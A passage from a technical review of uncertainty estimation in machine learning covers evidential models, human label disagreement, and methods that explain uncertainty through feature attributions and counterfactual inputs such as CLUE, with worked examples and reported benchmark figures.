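Changing one training setting makes the epistemic uncertainty eight times smaller, though the model has learned nothing more about the coin. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula. Shen and colleagues confirmed this on real images. As they added training data, accuracy rose but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant, although by definition it should shrink.

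Jürgens and colleagues proposed a more direct check. They train an ordinary model on each of many newly drawn training sets of the same size and measure how much the predictions for one input vary. An evidential model's uncertainty should roughly match this reference. They tried the check on a simulated problem with one input feature, 100 to 1,000 training examples and 100 resampled training sets. When the evidential model was trained to minimize average loss without an added penalty, its uncertainty was almost zero. With a penalty, its uncertainty was still far from the reference at every penalty weight they tried, especially where there were no training data. They don't regard the reference as the one true measure of epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the choice of model and training method.

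A better loss function may not solve the problem. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concludes that no loss seems to reward honest second-order predictions the way standard losses reward honest probabilities. It suggests that learning epistemic uncertainty requires a prior (an assumption made before seeing the data), which will inevitably affect the estimate.

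Defenders of evidential models can point out that many applications only require knowing which of two inputs is more uncertain. These models can be good at detecting unfamiliar images, and Shen and colleagues explain this by showing that the models' training closely resembles that of a known type of detector for such images. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the theoretical criticism but still uses evidential learning as a heuristic, stopping training early to keep the model from becoming too certain. That is reasonable as long as nobody reads the counts as amounts of evidence. In tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, evidential models were the best at ranking right and wrong answers, but they lost that advantage when models of similar accuracy were compared.

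Shen and colleagues also propose a fix. They train several ordinary models on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential model to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This model's epistemic uncertainty does shrink with more data, but the method loses much of the computational saving that made evidential models attractive.

### When people disagree about the label

Aleatoric uncertainty is easier to check, at least where several people have labelled the same image. If half of them see a deer and half a horse, the image is probably ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues compared uncertainty scores with this disagreement on ImageNet and found rank correlations between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost every method. A correlation of 1 was impossible because many images had exactly the same level of disagreement.

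*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) tested eight networks on small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10H) and on faces labelled by emotion (FER+). The correlation between human disagreement and the networks' confidence or entropy ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On 50.4% of the objects and 33.5% of the faces, all eight networks chose the same label although the annotators were divided. Singh and Pakrashi call these cases critical failures because the networks' agreement hides the ambiguity.

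The figure for objects is less alarming than it looks, because about 51 people labelled each photograph and a single dissenting vote made it count as ambiguous. If each person made a careless mistake 1% of the time, 40% of clear photographs would count as ambiguous. The faces had at most ten votes each, so the same error rate would affect no more than 10% of them. Whether a photograph shows a deer is also a matter of fact, and a network that gets it right may have good reason to be confident where people hesitate. For the emotion in a stranger's face, the only standard available is the annotators' votes.

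Facial expressions can also be used to test whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are distinct. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that its aleatoric score correlated with human disagreement at 0.657. Its epistemic score correlated with human disagreement at 0.586, although it should have little to do with ambiguous expressions.

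Models do better when they learn from annotators' disagreement. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the correlation was 0.785 for a model trained on this disagreement and 0.523 for one trained without it. The source of the labels also matters. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to judge handwritten digits. Some were artificial digits that an earlier team had generated to be ambiguous and labelled with a neural network. For about a third of these, people's most common answer differed from the network's label. Models trained on the human judgements matched human uncertainty, but models trained on the network's labels did not, even though they learned those labels easily.

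Calibration is also a less reliable test when people disagree about the correct label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that it makes no sense to count only the majority label as correct when people inherently disagree. Suppose that for every face in a set, 60% of annotators choose "sad" and 40% choose "neutral", and a model gives exactly those probabilities. If only the majority label counts as correct, the model is right every time but only 60% confident, so its calibration error is 0.40, while a model that gave "sad" a probability of 100% would have an error of zero.

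### What sensitivity proves

If a change too small to see shifts a model's uncertainty, either the estimate depends on something irrelevant or the change carried real information about the chance of error. The attacks described earlier are not enough on their own to tell which is true.

One reason to treat a prediction-preserving change as irrelevant to uncertainty is that it leaves both the object and the model's answer the same, so a wrong answer stays wrong. Ledda and colleagues could often greatly raise or lower the predictive entropy for the same image, and it is hard to see how one image could justify both values. An attacker also computes the change from the model, not from anything in the world, so a pattern added to make a wrong answer look certain is not real evidence for that answer.

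A small input change may carry real information, because people can't see everything that predicts a label. Wimmer and colleagues mention that shortcuts can consist of high-frequency noise invisible to the human eye. Suppose one hospital's scanner leaves a faint noise pattern, and the model makes more mistakes on that hospital's scans. Uncertainty that rises with the pattern is then useful, and adding the pattern to another scan will raise the uncertainty for no visible reason. A change can also move an image away from the training data, where the model should be more uncertain.

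Holding the predicted label fixed also biases the comparison, because the attacker discards every change that flips it. Suppose a certain kind of change makes 30% of correct predictions wrong and lowers the model's confidence in the rest. The lower confidence looks baseless if we examine only the images the attacker keeps, even though it reflects a real risk of error across all the changed images.

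This argument works better for rising uncertainty than for falling uncertainty. An invisible change to an input may be a valid reason for a model's uncertainty to rise, but a change computed to raise confidence in a wrong answer is not a valid reason for it to fall. The reversed rankings produced by Galil and El-Yaniv and by Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore show that uncertainty estimates can lose their connection with correctness on altered inputs, but not that the same estimates rest on invalid reasons on ordinary inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues found that scores on ImageNet separated right from wrong answers almost as well as before even when visible corruption had reduced accuracy below 25%, although on CIFAR-10 the scores deteriorated along with accuracy.

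One way to distinguish between the two explanations is to measure the invisible pattern in new, unaltered images and check whether, among images that otherwise look alike, the model makes more errors when the pattern is stronger. If it doesn't, the pattern is irrelevant. If it does, the next step is to repeat the comparison on data from another source, such as a different scanner, to see whether the link still holds or was a coincidence like the one between brightness and blur.

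Another test is to apply the same change to many images, keep those whose labels flip, and compare the rise in errors with the rise in uncertainty. A third test is to retrain the model with the pattern scattered at random across the classes. If accuracy on new images stays the same and the uncertainty stops responding to the pattern, the pattern was not necessary for the model's accuracy. If accuracy falls, the pattern carried information, at least for images from that source.

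## Explaining uncertainty by crediting input features

Each test for a valid reason starts with a suspected cause, such as a scanner's noise pattern. Uncertainty attribution can help find possible causes by dividing the uncertainty estimate for an input among the input's features, such as the pixels of a scan or the measurements in a patient's record.

Explaining only the prediction can miss features that affect its uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, X and Z, each evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The outcome is X plus random noise with a standard deviation of Z. The best prediction is X, so an explanation of the prediction gives X all the credit, even though Z alone determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

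In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model whose uncertainty depends strongly on age. Its predictions may be less reliable for some age groups, even when the training data are balanced by age.

### Slopes of the uncertainty

The simplest method measures how fast the uncertainty changes when one feature changes. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this separately for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their network takes an extra random input that stands for influences nobody measured, and the variance of its predictions splits into two parts:

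total variance = variance of the mean prediction across weights + average variance for fixed weights.

The variance across weights is epistemic, and the variance that remains when the weights are fixed is aleatoric. If σ is the square root of either part, the sensitivity to feature i is

average over test inputs of |∂σ/∂xᵢ|.

In a toy problem with two inputs, the first determined the shape of a curve and had few training examples at high values, while the second determined the amount of noise. As expected, epistemic uncertainty was sensitive mainly to the first input and aleatoric uncertainty to the second. In data from a ship's gas turbine, the air temperature and pressure at the compressor inlet did not vary. They had little effect on the predictions but did affect the epistemic uncertainty. This sensitivity is reasonable because the network was not trained on any other temperature or pressure.

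The method requires a lot of computation for these networks, at 40,000 forward passes per test input. It also treats each feature in isolation, and averaging over the test set obscures which features matter for a particular input.

A slope describes how the uncertainty would change if a feature changed, but it doesn't divide the existing uncertainty among the features. In the two-member ensemble with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), the variance is the square of the second input, so its slope with respect to that input is twice the input. At (2, 0.5) this slope is 1, although the variance is only 0.25. At (2, 0) the slopes for both features are zero, which suggests that neither matters, yet moving the second input by 0.5 in either direction raises the variance from 0 to 0.25. Depeweg and colleagues used standard deviations, which only partly avoids the problem. In this ensemble, the slope of the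 standard deviation with respect to the second input has size 1 except when that input is zero, where the slope is undefined.

### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, a standard method for explaining predictions, gives credits with a meaningful total. It starts from a reference input, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the actual input. At each step it multiplies a feature's slope by the change in that feature:

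credit of feature i = ∫₀¹ (∂H/∂xᵢ) × (dxᵢ/dα) dα,

where H is the entropy and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. The credits add up to the difference in entropy between the two ends. With variance in place of entropy, a straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 0.5) in the two-member ensemble gives feature 1 nothing and feature 2 the full 0.25.

If the reference image is black, black pixels in the input image get no credit, however much they affect the model. The half-faded images along the path are also unlike anything in the training data, which makes the credits noisy.

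*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) generates a better reference with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and turns codes back into plausible images. The method searches for a code whose image resembles the original and gets the same label with almost no uncertainty. For a badly written 9, this might be a clear 9. The path runs from this code to the original's code, so the images along it look realistic, and a short straight segment at the end corrects for imperfect reconstruction. Because the reference has almost no entropy, the credits add up to nearly all of the original's entropy.

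To test the method, they blurred the pixels with the most credit and measured how far the entropy fell. The table gives the largest reduction in entropy from blurring away up to 5% of an image's information content.

| Task | Plain reference, straight path | Generated reference, straight path | Generated reference and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 51% | 87% | 87% |
| Clothing | 20% | 43% | 39% |
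| Smiles | 8% | 18% | 32% |
| Arched eyebrows | 10% | 21% | 24% |
| Bags under the eyes | 12% | 15% | 17% |

For digits and clothing, most of the benefit came from the reference. The generated path helped only with faces, and even there, most of the entropy remained.

The reference always has the label that the model predicted. If the model classifies a 4 as a 9 but is uncertain, the credits explain why the image is not a clearer 9. This may be little help to someone who wants to know why the model did not classify it as a 4.

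The method requires an autoencoder that can produce realistic images, and two searches per image before the integration starts. Path integration also takes a lot of compute for large models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the compute as prohibitive for a language model with a trillion parameters, where it is also unclear whether the features should be tokens, sentences or whole documents.

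### Passing uncertainty back through the network

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoid the autoencoder and the searches. Their method, UA-Backprop, passes the uncertainty back from the output to the pixels:

1. It divides the uncertainty among the classes. Entropy and mutual information are both sums with one term per class. For the scan on which two networks gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each of the two classes gets half of the 0.53 bits of mutual information.
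2. Within each network, it divides each class's share among the logits, according to how strongly each logit affects that class's probability.
3. It spreads each logit's share over the pixels in proportion to a heat map of the pixels that affect that logit.

The credit of a pixel is then

(1/S) Σₛ Σᵢ U(s, i) × M(s, i),

where S is the number of networks, U(s, i) is the share of logit i in network s, and M(s, i) is the pixel's value in the heat map for that logit. The values in each heat map add up to 1, so the credits add up to the full uncertainty. None of them can be negative.

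Both properties hold whatever the heat maps contain, so neither shows that the credits are right. The heat maps are the weak point for epistemic uncertainty because they identify what affects each logit, not what makes the networks disagree. Suppose the outputs of the two-member ensemble are logits. The heat map multiplies the size of each weight by the input value, which at (2, 0.5) gives 2 for feature 1 and 0.5 for feature 2 in both members. Feature 1 would get more than half the credit for a disagreement it does not cause. In a deep network, the heat maps may differ between members, but the method averages them without measuring the difference.

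Wang and colleagues tested the method on ensembles by blurring the 2% or 5% of pixels with the most credit. Blurring 2% reduced epistemic uncertainty by up to 63% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and blurring 5% reduced it by up to 85% and 30%. The average reduction over four datasets and both amounts of blurring was 61%, only slightly better than the 58% for a version of integrated gradients that uses blurred images along its path.

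Wang and colleagues also used the credits to retrain networks on small training sets, giving extra weight to image regions in proportion to (1 − M) × M, where M is now a pixel's normalised credit. Accuracy averaged 51.4%, compared with 48.8% without the extra weight. They describe this as a way to ignore misleading regions. But if the normalised credits add up to 1 over hundreds of pixels, 1 − M is nearly 1 for most of them, so the regions with the most uncertainty get the most weight. The gain may come from concentrating on difficult parts of the image.

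The advantage of UA-Backprop is speed. It needs a single backward pass through the ensemble, while integrated gradients needs many.

### Sharing out entropy

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are an input's features, revealed one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is how much revealing it changes a chosen payoff, averaged over all possible orders.

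In their experiments, Watson and colleagues used this payoff for a set of features S:

v(S) = average entropy when the features in S have their actual values and the others vary.

The Shapley values then add up to the entropy for this input minus the average entropy over all inputs. In the example with X and Z, the entropy of the outcome is log₂ Z plus a constant, and log₂ Z averages −1.44. X's Shapley value is therefore zero, and Z's is log₂ Z + 1.44 bits. A noise level of 0.9 adds 1.29 bits to the average entropy, and one of 0.1 subtracts 1.88 bits.

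A feature can therefore get credit for making a prediction more certain, which UA-Backprop does not allow. In the two-member ensemble, with variance as the payoff, feature 2 has a negative Shapley value at (2, 0) because the variance there is below average, even though the slope at that point was zero.

Watson and colleagues also define a payoff based on information gain, v(S) = −H(Y | x_S), where H(Y | x_S) is the entropy of the outcome Y given only the features in S. These Shapley values add up to the information that all the features together give about the outcome. X also gets credit under this payoff, because knowing X reduces uncertainty about the outcome. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) notes that other payoffs explain the model's residuals or the width of a prediction interval. Shapley values for the same model can therefore differ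 from one payoff to another without any of them being wrong.

The main test used simulated data with ten features, five that determined the average outcome and five that determined the noise. The Shapley values for the predicted noise were close to zero for the features that affected only the average. With half the data missing, a randomly chosen feature from the noise group still ranked above a randomly chosen feature from the other group with probability 0.68. In four real datasets, adding slight noise to one feature of the test data gave that feature large positive or negative credits.

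Calculating each feature's credit exactly is impractical for images. Even 40 features give more than 500 billion sets to consider for each feature, so researchers sample the sets. They must also decide how the hidden features vary. If the features vary independently, the model may receive combinations that never occur, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms.

### Explaining a predicted variance

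Iversen and colleagues give the network a second output that predicts the variance of the outcome, then apply an existing attribution method to that output. Their training loss for each example is

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²,

where y is the true value, μ the prediction and σ² the predicted variance. For a fixed μ, the average loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns how large its errors tend to be. An existing model needs only one extra output and some fine-tuning, and the remaining cost is that of the chosen attribution method. The approach assumes Gaussian noise and covers only aleatoric uncertainty.

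Iversen and colleagues tested approximate Shapley values of the predicted variance on simulated data in which 5 of 75 features determined the noise. For individual inputs, these values recovered an average of 85% of the noise features when the noise followed a simple rule and 70% when it followed a more complex one.

Another experiment used images with two handwritten digits. The white digit determined the average of the target value and the grey one determined its noise. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit back through a network layer by layer, assigned 94% of the credit for the predicted variance to the grey digit. Integrated gradients assigned only 38% to the grey digit and 62% to the white one. Both methods were explaining the same predicted variance from the same network, so the attribution method alone can produce a misleading map. The network also had separate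 parts for predicting the average and the variance, which probably made the noise easier to trace than in most models.

In real data, the same features often affect both the prediction and its uncertainty. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a network that corrects a spacecraft's gyroscope readings. The y-axis gyroscope got the most credit for both the correction and its predicted variance.

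Another option is to build the uncertainty estimate from parts that already belong to individual features. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) combines a model's errors in reconstructing each feature of a patient's data, and credits each feature with its own error. Attribution is then simple, but the researcher still has to show that a badly reconstructed feature makes a wrong prediction more likely.

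### Comparing the explanations of ensemble members

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) explains the disagreement within an ensemble by computing a separate explanation of each member's prediction and measuring how these explanations vary together.

Let e(m, i) be the credit that feature i gets for the output of member m, and let ē(i) be the average of that credit over the M members. For every pair of features i and j, the method computes a covariance:

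R(i, j) = (1/M) Σₘ [e(m, i) − ē(i)] × [e(m, j) − ē(j)].

Each diagonal entry, R(i, i), is the variance of feature i's credit. An off-diagonal entry, R(i, j), is positive if the members that give feature i unusually high credit also tend to give feature j unusually high credit, and negative if they tend to give feature j unusually low credit.

If each member's credits add up to its output, all the entries of R add up to the predictive variance. To see why, write the difference between a member's output y(m) and the average output ȳ as a sum over features:

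y(m) − ȳ = Σᵢ [e(m, i) − ē(i)].

Squaring both sides gives one product for every pair of features:

[y(m) − ȳ]² = Σᵢ Σⱼ [e(m, i) − ē(i)] × [e(m, j) − ē(j)].

Averaging over the members turns the left side into the predictive variance and each product on the right into R(i, j).

For the two-member ensemble at (2, 0.5), multiplying each weight by its input gives these credits:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
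|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Member 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both members assign feature 1 a credit of 2, so it contributes no variance, and its covariance with feature 2 is zero. All of the variance of 0.25 therefore goes to feature 2. Feature 1 is more important for the prediction, but its credit does not differ between the members.

At (2, 0), both members assign zero credit to feature 2, and every entry of R is zero, as it should be when there is no variance to divide. But the members' slopes for feature 2 are still 1 and −1, which have a variance of 1, so a step of length h in feature 2 creates a variance of h². Bley and colleagues prove that for piecewise linear networks, the covariance of the members' slopes is half the second derivative of the predictive variance. This covariance can therefore detect a sensitivity that the first derivative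 misses.

The covariance of the slopes may be more useful than the credits to someone worried about small input changes. An attacker who moves the input from (2, 0.5) to (2, 0) removes both the disagreement and the credits but doesn't change the slopes.

Multiplying slopes by input values also makes the credits depend on where a feature's zero is set. Suppose we add 1 to every value of feature 2 and adjust the members' constant terms to keep their outputs the same. The members' credits for feature 2 would then be 1.5 and −1.5, with a variance of 2.25, although the predictive variance would still be 0.25. The constant terms offset the change but get no credit, so the entries no longer add up to the predictive variance.

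The method needs one explanation per ensemble member, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of members. It works for any uncertainty estimate based on the variance of several predictions, including Monte Carlo dropout. But Schiller and colleagues consider some attribution methods unsuitable, including common approximations to Shapley values, whose random sampling makes the members' explanations differ even where the members agree.

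### What the diagonal leaves out

For an image of 10,000 pixels, R has 100 million entries. To get a heat map, researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which discards every interaction between features. Two small examples show how much this can matter.

| Credits from member 1 | Credits from member 2 | Diagonal | Off-diagonal total | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 |
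| 1 and −1 | −1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | −2 | 0 |

The diagonals are identical, but the members disagree strongly in one case and not at all in the other. The diagonal also has no negative entries, so it can't show that one feature cancels the disagreement caused by another.

The loss is far greater when many tiny changes add up. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, two members agreed until an attacker changed every input by 0.01. This raised one output by 1 and lowered the other by 1, so the variance rose from 0 to 1. With the unaltered image as the reference, each pixel's credit is 0.0001 above average in one member and 0.0001 below average in the other. Every entry of R is therefore 0.0001², or 0.00000001. The 10,000 diagonal entries add up to only 0.0001, so 99.99% of the variance is in the interactions. The heat map would also be flat, because no pixel matters more than any other.

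Instead of using the diagonal, one can add up each row of R, which splits every interaction equally between its two features. The credits then add up to the full variance, and some can be negative. In the attack example, each pixel would get 0.0001, so the total would be right but the map would still be flat.

Bley and colleagues found that the diagonal worked slightly better than the row sums. They removed features in order of credit from seven tabular datasets and tracked the remaining variance of a ten-member ensemble. The area under the variance curve averaged 0.269 for the diagonal and 0.284 for the row sums, where lower is better. They suggest that interactions become unreliable as removing features moves the input away from the original. This supports using the diagonal to find a few features that cause uncertainty on their own, but the test did not cover cases where many tiny changes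 act together.

### Finding what the training data lack

Bley and colleagues also tested whether attributions can locate a gap in the training data. They removed every picture with eyeglasses from a set of celebrity photographs, then trained five networks to classify the people in the remaining pictures as male or female. They then fine-tuned a copy of this ensemble on the missing pictures, and repeated the experiment with hats.

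For each experiment, they took the test images showing the missing item, eyeglasses or a hat, and selected the 100 whose uncertainty fell most after fine-tuning. Heat maps from the diagonal of R showed that the item was a main source of the original ensemble's uncertainty and contributed less after fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2% with the eyeglasses pictures and from 98.0% to 98.3% with the hat pictures.

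These results support the method, but only under favourable conditions. The researchers knew in advance what was missing and examined the images on which adding it helped most. They did not compare the fine-tuning with the same amount of training on other images, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from the extra training itself.

A study of German electricity prices was closer to real discovery. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks to forecast the next day's prices and explained the networks' disagreement during a storm in February 2020. High renewable production and low demand each contributed, and the interaction between them was strong around midnight. This suggested that the disagreement depended on residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production. Over the whole month, uncertainty was indeed higher when residual demand was low. A heat map of the diagonal alone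 would not have shown the interaction that led to this idea.

### Where the doubt is and why it is there

The main objection to all these methods is that an attribution shows which features the uncertainty depends on, but not why. Suppose a heat map puts most of the uncertainty about a photograph on a hat. The networks may have seen too few hats. The hat may hide hair that would have helped classify the photograph. Or the networks may have learned conflicting shortcuts from the few hats in the training data. The heat map could look the same in all three cases, but the first and third call for more varied pictures of hats, while the second calls for a photograph without the hat.

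Attributing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately should help to distinguish these cases, and Depeweg, Wang, Watson and their colleagues all do this. But the two estimates are often correlated, especially in fine-tuned networks, and separate heat maps can't be more reliable than the estimates they explain.

A correct attribution can also credit a feature that isn't a valid reason for uncertainty. In the hospital example, an accurate method would give all the credit to brightness, whether or not darkness itself caused the errors. Finding out whether it did would require an experiment, such as darkening sharp scans and counting the model's errors.

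The objection limits what an attribution proves, but an attribution can still help in choosing which experiment to run. In the photograph study, fine-tuning on hats provided the evidence that unfamiliarity caused the uncertainty. In the electricity study, the proposed cause came from knowledge of the market. When renewable production is high and demand is low, some fossil-fuel plants sell below cost because reducing their output is expensive, and prices become harder to predict. The attribution identified which hours and variables to look at, but a correlation over one month is not enough to confirm that explanation.

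## Explaining uncertainty by counterfactual inputs, concepts and classes

A heat map can show that a model's uncertainty about a digit comes from one stroke, but not how the stroke would have to change. A counterfactual explanation of uncertainty shows the original input beside a changed version on which the model would be more certain. For a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the changed version might be a clear 9 with the loop closed.

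### Searching for a more certain input

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, introduced a method called Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, or CLUE. Like the attribution method of Perez and colleagues, it relies on a variational autoencoder, whose decoder g turns a short code into a plausible input. CLUE searches for the code z that minimises

H(g(z)) + λ × ‖g(z) − x‖₁,

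where H is the model's uncertainty, x is the original input and the second term is the sum of the absolute changes to its features. A larger λ keeps the result closer to the original. The search has five steps:

1. Encode the original input to get a starting code.
2. Decode the code and run the model on the result to get its uncertainty.
3. Use the gradient to adjust the code so that the objective falls.
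4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 35 times, stopping early if progress stalls.
5. Decode the final code and highlight how the result differs from the original.

Antorán and colleagues tested whether counterfactual inputs help people predict when a model will be uncertain. In each question, participants saw a case on which the model was uncertain and a similar case on which it was certain, then said whether it would be certain about a new case. The cases came from two tabular datasets, one on law students and one on criminal defendants. Forty graduate students in machine learning each answered 18 questions, with ten students assigned to each of four ways of choosing the certain case.

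| Source of the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Real case that a person judged similar | 62.2% |
| Random real case | 61.7% |
| One step down the slope of the uncertainty | 52.8% |

CLUE's lead is large, though the tables had only four and seven features. The task measures only how well people can predict the model's uncertainty. In the hospital example, where confidence depended only on brightness, a participant who spotted the rule would answer every question correctly, even though brightness was not a valid reason for confidence.

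Another test checked whether the changes removed real ambiguity or exploited a weakness in the model. The researchers generated artificial data from a separate model so they could calculate the true uncertainty of any input. They then scored each method on how much its changes reduced the true uncertainty, or the model's error, and how far they moved the input. CLUE and a rival method that replaces selected features each scored best in four of ten comparisons. On handwritten digits, which have far more features than the tabular data, CLUE was clearly better.

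### Several counterfactuals, or one change for many inputs

An ambiguous digit might become a clear 7 or a clear 9, but a single counterfactual shows only one of these. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, developed three extensions of CLUE. The first, which they introduced in the workshop paper *δ-CLUE* (2021), runs many searches from random starting points and keeps each code within a distance δ of the original's code. With a larger δ, the searches can reach lower uncertainty, but the resulting images may look less like the original. Many of the searches produce nearly the same counterfactual.

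The second extension, ∇-CLUE, runs several searches together and rewards them for finding different answers. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, one of its diversity measures is

1 − 1/(1 + d)².

This is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 at a distance of 1. In tests with ten counterfactuals per input, a larger reward also increased diversity by almost every other measure, and average uncertainty rose only a little.

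The third, GLAM-CLUE, avoids searching for each new input. It learns one shift in the code that turns uncertain 4s into certain 4s, then adds that shift to the code of any new uncertain 4. After 17.6 seconds of training, this took 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.68 for CLUE. The best versions also trained on CLUE counterfactuals, which take extra time to generate. Because every uncertain 4 gets the same shift, GLAM-CLUE is better for finding what such digits have in common than for explaining a particular one.

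The model still classified 98% of GLAM-CLUE's results as a 4, compared with 87% of CLUE's. When the label changes, the counterfactual shows how the model could predict a different class with low uncertainty, which may not be what the user wanted to know. Ley and colleagues did not test any of the extensions on people.

### The same objective as an attack

An overconfidence attack also looks for a small input change that makes the model more certain. The two objectives are:

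- **Attack:** minimise H(x′) over all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and the same predicted label.
- **CLUE:** minimise H(g(z)) + λ × ‖g(z) − x‖₁ over all codes z.

The attack and CLUE both lower the same uncertainty. The attack caps the change to each pixel and CLUE penalises the total change, but an attacker could use either rule. Only the attack has to keep the label. CLUE has an optional term for keeping the prediction similar, but Antorán and colleagues set its weight to zero in their main experiments.

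CLUE differs from an adversarial attack mainly in its decoder g. If g could produce every possible image, CLUE would be an attack with a different limit on the size of the change. Without a decoder, gradient descent on the uncertainty turned an ambiguous digit into a noisy image with low entropy. The last row of the user study results shows that participants who saw examples made this way did little better than guessing.

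A decoder also restricts the search to far fewer directions. If an image has 10,000 pixels and a code has 20 numbers, small changes to the code can move the image in at most 20 independent directions. For 20 random directions, the √(d/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues would require a change about 22 times as long as the shortest one with the same effect. The decoder's directions are not random, because training fits them to the ways real images vary, so a change along them is also more likely to mean something to a person.

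### When the generator is wrong

Restricting explanations to realistic inputs works only as well as the generator (here, the autoencoder) can reproduce the data. Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE with autoencoders too small to reproduce unusual strokes. Encoding and decoding an uncertain digit made the classifier much more certain, even before any search. The resulting explanations highlighted strokes the autoencoder couldn't draw, whether or not those strokes had caused the uncertainty. Larger autoencoders reached the same final uncertainty with smaller changes, so some of the changes made with the smaller autoencoders had been unnecessary.

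A simple safeguard is to show the plain reconstruction as well, and to attribute to the search only the changes from that reconstruction. But this fails if the generator omits the feature that causes the uncertainty. For example, if a scanner's faint noise pattern makes a model uncertain and the generator can't reproduce the pattern, the uncertainty disappears before the search begins, so the search can't identify its cause.

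A generator can mislead even when it models the data accurately. In the hospital example, every dark scan is also blurred, so a generator trained on these scans learns that brighter scans are sharper. When it is used to produce a realistic scan on which the model would be more certain, the result is both brighter and sharper. A radiologist would naturally conclude that blur had caused the uncertainty, even though the model responded only to brightness. Brightening the scan without sharpening it would reveal the mistake, but the generator excludes that image as unrealistic.

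*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that image generators trained on very large datasets may carry social biases into the explanations. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier, the generator or a flaw in the search.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, measured this problem for counterfactuals that change a label. They compared each counterfactual with real examples of the new class and with examples drawn from what the classifier had learned about that class. Their method, ECCCo, uses no separate generator and favours inputs that are typical of the class according to the classifier. The table shows average distances for Californian housing data; lower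 is better.

| Classifier | Method | Distance from real examples | Distance from the classifier's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Nearest counterfactual | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| Ordinary ensemble | Separate generator | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary ensemble | ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Ensemble also trained to model its inputs | Nearest counterfactual | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| Ensemble also trained to model its inputs | Separate generator | 0.59 | 1.39 |
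| Ensemble also trained to model its inputs | ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

The separate generator's counterfactuals were equally realistic for both ensembles, although the ordinary ensemble had learned much less about what houses are like. A realistic counterfactual is therefore, by itself, no evidence that the classifier has learned what real houses are like. ECCCo's counterfactuals became realistic only when the classifier had learned this. However, the second measure favours ECCCo because ECCCo optimises nearly the same quantity.

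### Whether a robust model can replace the generator

In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) used the classifier's own uncertainty instead of a generator. They argue that an input with low epistemic uncertainty should resemble the training data, and one with low aleatoric uncertainty should be unambiguous. Their method changes an input so that the classifier assigns it to a chosen class. If the classifier gives that class a probability of 1, the entropy of its prediction is 0, so the objective only has to raise that probability and needs no separate term for uncertainty.

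The method adapts an adversarial attack. It repeatedly changes whichever feature has the strongest effect on an ensemble's average loss, and stops when confidence in the chosen class passes a threshold. To measure realism, the researchers divided the error of an autoencoder trained on the new class by the error of one trained on the original class, so a lower ratio is more realistic. On handwritten digits, the ratio was 0.98 for their method, 1.11 for the original attack and 1.12 for an earlier method that uses an autoencoder. Adversarial training improved the ratio further, as did adding ensemble members, up to about ten.

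A ratio of 0.98 means that the altered digits resembled the new class barely more than the old one. The test also relies on autoencoders, so judging the result still requires generators. When Altmeyer and colleagues applied the method to a simple digit classifier that had not been trained for robustness, the resulting image looked like an adversarial example, even though the classifier was very confident about it.

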